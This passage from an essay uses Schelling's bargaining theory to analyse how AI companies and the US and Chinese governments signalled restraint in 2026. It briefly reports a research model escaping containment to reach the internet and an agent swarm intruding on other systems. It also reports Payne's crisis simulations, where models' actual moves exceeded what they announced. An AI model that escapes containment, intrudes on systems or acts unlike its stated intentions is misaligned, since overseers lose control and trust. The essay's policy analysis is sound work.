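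Global Times is not a neutral judge, but it made Schelling's argument about words and actions, and others drew similar conclusions. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking to slow the race was in the lead. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause earlier in the year, observers also linked it to the stock listing, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

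The commercial explanation is incomplete, though. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, and AI stocks fell that week. Amodei may also have sincerely believed in the danger, even though announcing it suited his company.

For a Chinese company, the essay's terms were a bigger problem than its sincerity. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger, and he supported continued controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He was therefore inviting Chinese developers to slow down while they were behind and accept staying behind. In Korea each side had something to gain from leaving the other's sanctuary alone, but here restraint would have preserved only one side's lead.

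### A pause for repairs and a delay in training

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In November, it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped because of a containment failure in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. A rival could easily have mistaken the pause for a response to Amodei's essay, published eight days before it began. But a company that pauses to repair its containment is not asking others to stop, and it resumes once it is satisfied with the repair. After the episode, OpenAI had a rule that Schelling would have recognised as sharp, since its frontier training now runs with no live internet access.

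Anthropic announced a more deliberate delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the files that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

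Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half the lead. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, without giving a cause. If investors were applauding the delay, the signal cost Anthropic less than it appeared to.

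In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He expects good practices to spread through recruits and customers, and was not relying on rivals to work out what the delay meant. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. This is closer to competition for staff than to Schelling's bargaining, and it could work even if every rival thought Anthropic's motives were selfish.

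The table applies the four tests drawn from Schelling's chapter. The verdicts are judgement calls, and the companies did not describe their moves in these terms.

| Step in 2026 | Can rivals see it? | Is it sharp? | Can they reciprocate? | Did they recognise a message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Yes | No; the old pledge depended on Anthropic's view of its own safety measures | Yes, by loosening their own pledges | Critics saw a retreat |
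| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April to June | Yes | No; some companies had access | Only with a comparable model | Disputed |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown, September | They could see the essay, but not any slowing | No; "slower" has degrees | American rivals could; Chinese companies had little reason to | American rivals agreed in words; Global Times saw a bid for dominance |
| OpenAI pauses, September to October | Only through OpenAI's account | Yes, for its most capable models | Yes | OpenAI probably did not intend one |
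| Anthropic stops general releases, by November | Yes | Fairly; Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Only through Anthropic or its evaluators | Fairly; there is a date, but Anthropic can extend it | Yes | Too early to tell |

### What rivals cannot see

Anyone can easily check whether a company has released a model, but checking whether it has slowed its training requires access to its staff, records or computers. According to the newsletter The Signal, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and disclosed this afterwards. Rivals could not match the pause because they learned of it only after it had ended.

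Withholding a model can even hide a faster race. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public had already seen some results, since a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. (When Yicai's *"模型太强而不敢发布"？* (2026) relayed the story in China, it added that some people took such warnings for boastful marketing.)

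A company that doesn't release its best model can still use it to build the next one. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if Anthropic lost six weeks of work in a year, it would still make as much progress as in about 92 weeks at the old speed.

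This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. A simple calculation shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose two companies decide each round whether to hold back or race. With invented payoffs, each earns 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that races while its rival holds back earns 5. Each round is worth *d* times the one before. A cheater races undetected for *k* rounds, then its rival finds out and both race in every later round.

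Holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth (5 − 4*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*), because the cheater's income drops from 5 to 1 after *k* rounds. Restraint therefore holds as long as

*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With *d* = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven. Restraint therefore survives if the rival takes six rounds to respond but not if it takes seven, even with the same payoffs and intentions. A more valuable lead in AI leaves much less time to respond. If the payoff for cheating is 9, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the rival has to respond within two rounds.

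Real companies would also have to worry about false alarms, which the model leaves out. Even so, the calculation shows that a limit on releases is fairly easy to sustain, because rivals would notice a violation at once. But such a limit may not slow the race. A limit on training would slow it but be harder to sustain, because a company could break the limit for months before anyone knew.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

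In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should measure what happens before release by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, developers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower number means better prediction.

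overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

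The same perplexity per token can mean different things at different companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's breakthrough model. Developers can correct for this, as several OpenAI researchers quickly replied, for instance by averaging over characters. But they would first have to agree on the correction and the test text.

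A harder problem is that a limit on perplexity could miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

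It is also unclear whether any value on this scale could stand out. Round numbers do attract people. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a car salesman whose lowest price comes to $2,507.63 is practically inviting the buyer to bargain him down to $2,500. OpenAI's window contains one candidate. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.693 gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of one half. Two strangers might both think of one half, but it would represent different levels of skill if their models split text differently.

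A number may not hold as a limit even if everyone can find it. Zero degrees is an obvious stopping place on the continuous scale of temperature because water freezes there, but nothing comparable happens at 0.70. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. A developer at 0.70 who wants to go to 0.69 can therefore say accurately that nobody knows of any difference between them. Schelling made the same objection to allowing ten nuclear weapons.

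Pachocki has a partial answer, because he wants developers to agree openly. Armies in Korea needed a river as a boundary because they could hardly talk to each other, whereas companies can negotiate an arbitrary number and write it down, as governments do with speed limits. But drivers obey those limits partly because the police have radar, and a perplexity limit would need its own inspectors. It would also need rules against gaming. The AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a developer could easily worsen a model's score while hardly hurting the abilities it cares about. He would rather cap computing power.

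Publishing the figures was a better signal than proposing the limit. Pachocki conceded that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, so the company had given up some secrecy it could not recover to make the offer, though it also advertised the strength of its unreleased model. Its rivals could reciprocate simply by publishing their own scores. Eight days later, on 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to do so.

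## Governments signalling restraint and resolve over AI, 2024 to 2026

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit on AI comes close to Schelling's "no gas" because it is a flat rule that needs no scale or shared test, and it covers weapons that people had treated as special for decades.

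Donald Trump and Xi seemed to widen the rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

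The word "any" sets an all-or-none limit, whereas "major" requires someone to decide whether shooting down a drone qualifies. "Involved" is also loose, because it covers both an officer who approves every target and one who switches the system on in the morning and leaves it running.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions, and he is calling for human control, whereas Bessent described an existing agreement. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than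 a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Better wording would not make a breach easier to detect, because a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one launched by an officer. A bomb dropped north of the Yalu, by contrast, left a crater. The evidence of a breach would be in software and command records that no military shows to its rivals. The limit may still hold, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. But that also makes it a weak signal, because a government reveals little about its intentions by keeping a promise it would have kept anyway.

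### Threatening sabotage

Proposals for signalling resolve have been bolder. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone could threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to act in either case. Sabotage could start with covertly degrading a training run and escalate to attacking data centres. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change it.

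To keep such a standoff stable, they want states to spell out their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, objects that nobody can tell when the threat applies, because *Superintelligence Strategy* does not precisely define a "destabilizing" project. Hendrycks later gave an example, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But automation advances by degrees, so a state can move forward in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. The speed-up that Amodei described in September 2026 is some way towards Hendrycks's line, but nobody can say how far. Schelling would have expected this difficulty, which is the same one as with "some Chinese".

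MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs those inspections to know whether an attack is justified.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak, because a state that expects to dominate the world with AI is unlikely to give up over a delay. If someone tampers with a model, its developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

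Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a victim who blames a bug learns nothing about where the limit is. If the attacker claims responsibility, the victim's leaders come under pressure to retaliate in public. The escalation ladder is meant to give the other side chances to back down, but American officials hoped gradual bombing would do the same in 1965, and North Vietnam did not back down.

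MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government can watch a factory more easily than it can judge how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. But the earlier line would require states to give up more. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep developing AI without bidding for dominance, whereas MIRI's version would forestall advanced AI altogether. MIRI accepts that this would delay some benefits. A ceiling on chips is still a number, so governments would probably have to negotiate it openly. MIRI sees promise in combining threats with assurances and shared benefits.

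### Promising not to abuse a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on assurances, asking how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such an abuse of power "trampling". A rival that expects to be trampled might start a preventive war to stop the United States from gaining the advantage. They doubt that AI will make such dominance possible, but a rival's fear of it could still cause a war. Restraint in their sense concerns how a country uses its power, so it would not require American companies to slow down.

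Their models adapt Fearon's work on how leaders signal resolve. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States first chooses a signal, which the rival sees before deciding whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains its overwhelming advantage and decides whether to use it to trample the rival. Only an aggressive state gets an extra payoff from trampling.

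Suppose that the United States would lose 10 in a war, that an aggressive government values trampling at 100, and that the rival will attack unless it sees a signal. A restrained government gains 10 by avoiding war, so it will sacrifice up to 10 to send a signal that works. An aggressive government gains the same 10 and can expect 100 more later, so it will sacrifice up to 110. If the signal is a sunk cost, which the sender bears whatever it does afterwards, the aggressive government will match any sacrifice the restrained one would make, so the rival learns nothing from the signal.

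Patell and Guest prove this for any positive values. It takes a much smaller sunk cost to deter a restrained state from signalling restraint than to deter an aggressive one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender incurs them whether or not it acts aggressively. With threats, by contrast, the sender who means it usually has more to gain from being believed. The low-stakes games in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, where hostile players could profit by pretending to be friendly, were a mild version of the problem.

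A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works differently. An aggressive government that gains 100 from trampling would still do it if the penalty were 60, because it would come out 40 ahead. If the penalty were above 100, it would lose by trampling.

A sufficient penalty makes the rival safe but does not reveal which kind of government it is facing, because in the basic model both kinds accept the penalty and keep the promise. To make the two kinds behave differently, Patell and Guest have to add the assumption that an aggressive government would rather fight a war now than hold an advantage it could not use. With the numbers above, the penalty would then have to be at least 110.

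A penalty that large is hard to find, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other countries normally punish a breach later, but a dominant United States might no longer care what they did. Financial penalties do not help much, because a sum that looks huge today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

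Patell and Guest's best candidate is a deposit of AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It would lose nothing as long as it kept its commitments. An aggressive government might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike both the host country and its intended victim at the same time. In a footnote, they also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant.

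Intentions can also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. The next president may be more aggressive, or the current one may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were trampled and 10 if there were a war. According to the paper's last appendix, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 5% chance (10/200) that a restrained government will turn aggressive.

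The appendix applies this formula to promises backed by a penalty, where it doesn't quite follow. A penalty above 100 would deter a government that turned aggressive later just as well as one that was aggressive from the start. The 5% threshold matters if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders value domination at more than 100. In those cases the rival relies on American goodwill, and a small doubt about that goodwill is enough to cause war.

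### Taking the option away

The most reliable promise would be one that the United States could not break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Under such a guarantee, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for trampling, or refuse to use them even if the government ordered it.

Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably. The rival would also have to verify that no secret data centre held a different model, which is hard to prove. Controlling the AI directly would not be enough either, because a model that refused to design weapons might still produce research that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that did not refuse.

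The guarantee could instead be built into the weapons. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy attack, so it would have to determine correctly whether an attack had happened, and each side would have a reason to deceive it. A weapon that disables itself when it crosses a border would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location. This location lock is also the paper's closest equivalent to Schelling's river, though a rival would have to trust that nobody had removed the lock.

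Patell and Guest also list steps that the United States could take soon, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes. The details of such steps can cause problems. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no troops and end within hours, so it could fall outside that definition. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

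### Why doubt helps

All of this assumes the worst case, in which the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and that it would like to use that power. Patell and Guest consider it more realistic that the rival is unsure about American capabilities and intentions, and they argue that restraint is much easier to signal in that case.

The same invented numbers, under which the rival attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 5%, show why. If the rival is certain that the United States will become dominant, it holds off only if it puts the chance of abuse at 5% or lower. Now suppose it sees a 50% chance that dominance through AI is possible at all, and a 40% chance that the United States would achieve it if so. The chance of American dominance is then 20%, and the rival can tolerate up to a 25% chance of abuse (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). A modest signal that lowered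 its estimate of abuse from 50% to 20% would then prevent a war, but the same signal would change nothing if the rival were certain of American dominance.

The rival may also expect to catch up, so the assurance might only have to last until then. This is the paper's most useful result because it means that weak measures could still be useful. It also means that they may stop working as AI improves, because each breakthrough makes dominance look more feasible and the same promise less reassuring.

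### Whose restraint is it?

A rival government also has to work out who is sending the signal. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The writers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, a London-based company with an American owner, as an extension of American state power.

If Anthropic or OpenAI delayed a release for safety reasons, readers like these could think Washington had made the decision. They would have some grounds, since the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. The more control the US government has over releases, the harder it is to read a delay as a company's own choice. A hacking model that the public cannot use might be held by a cautious developer or by an intelligence agency. A delay ordered by officials is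 also weak evidence of what the company was willing to give up.

A government that wanted rivals to recognise its restraint could commit to a defensive catch-up period. After a capability jump like that in Mythos, it would hold back offensive use and wide release for a fixed time while defenders repaired their software, and China would promise to do the same after its own jumps. A fixed period is a clearer limit than "selected partners", and rivals could see whether the release came early. It would also fit Patell and Guest's point that reassurance may only need to be temporary.

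However, nobody outside could check whether an intelligence agency was using the model in the meantime, and the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a jump. The United States would also do most of the waiting as long as American companies lead, and the promise would restrict China little until it moved ahead. The idea is more promising as a clause in a negotiated agreement than as a gesture one side makes in the hope that the other will copy it.

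### A dialogue and an incident channel

Unlike Schelling's armies, Washington and Beijing can talk to each other. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs.

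The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese text using "AI" in both places. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". "SI" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but Hendrycks and his co-authors use "superintelligence" for something far more powerful. An "SI incident" could therefore be almost any serious AI failure in Trump's sense, or something that has never happened in Hendrycks's.

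Governments can settle this kind of question through negotiation but not through their actions. When one side holds fire, its opponent cannot infer which incidents to report or what kind of notice to give, and Berkowitz noted that the September agreement left both unclear. Negotiators could also replace "major military action" with a list of actions, or specify what a human has to know and approve before a weapon fires.

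The channel could matter most when an accident looks like an attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's swarm did to other systems, Beijing might see a deliberate operation. Washington could quickly call to explain that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call would be more convincing if it came before Beijing noticed the intrusion, or if it included technical details that helped to stop it.

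Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced the understanding he described afterwards and, by Xinhua's account, an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua did not mention shared testing practices or the incident channel.

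Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. When Bessent announced the understanding on human control in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the understanding and keeping that lead, but a Chinese official who shared the fears that Patell and Guest describe might well see one, because the chip controls are costly while the words about human control required no sacrifice.

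Patell and Guest still think such talks are useful. Private assurances carry little weight because they are easy to give, but regular contact lets a rival notice when intentions are changing and gives the two sides a place to negotiate stronger commitments.

### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested some of Schelling's ideas on AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, so Payne could compare the two.

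Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the crisis grew. GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained in games with no deadline, and lost them as opponents learned that it would not escalate. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises, and no model ever surrendered.

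The result for restraint fits Schelling's argument that holding back sends a message only if the other side believes the restraint could end. But it is weak evidence about governments, because it comes from only twenty-one games among three models, all since superseded. The models had no cities to lose and did not answer to generals or voters. They had also probably learned from texts about nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, so they may have been imitating the theory that the games seemed to test. Real leaders have behaved very differently, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
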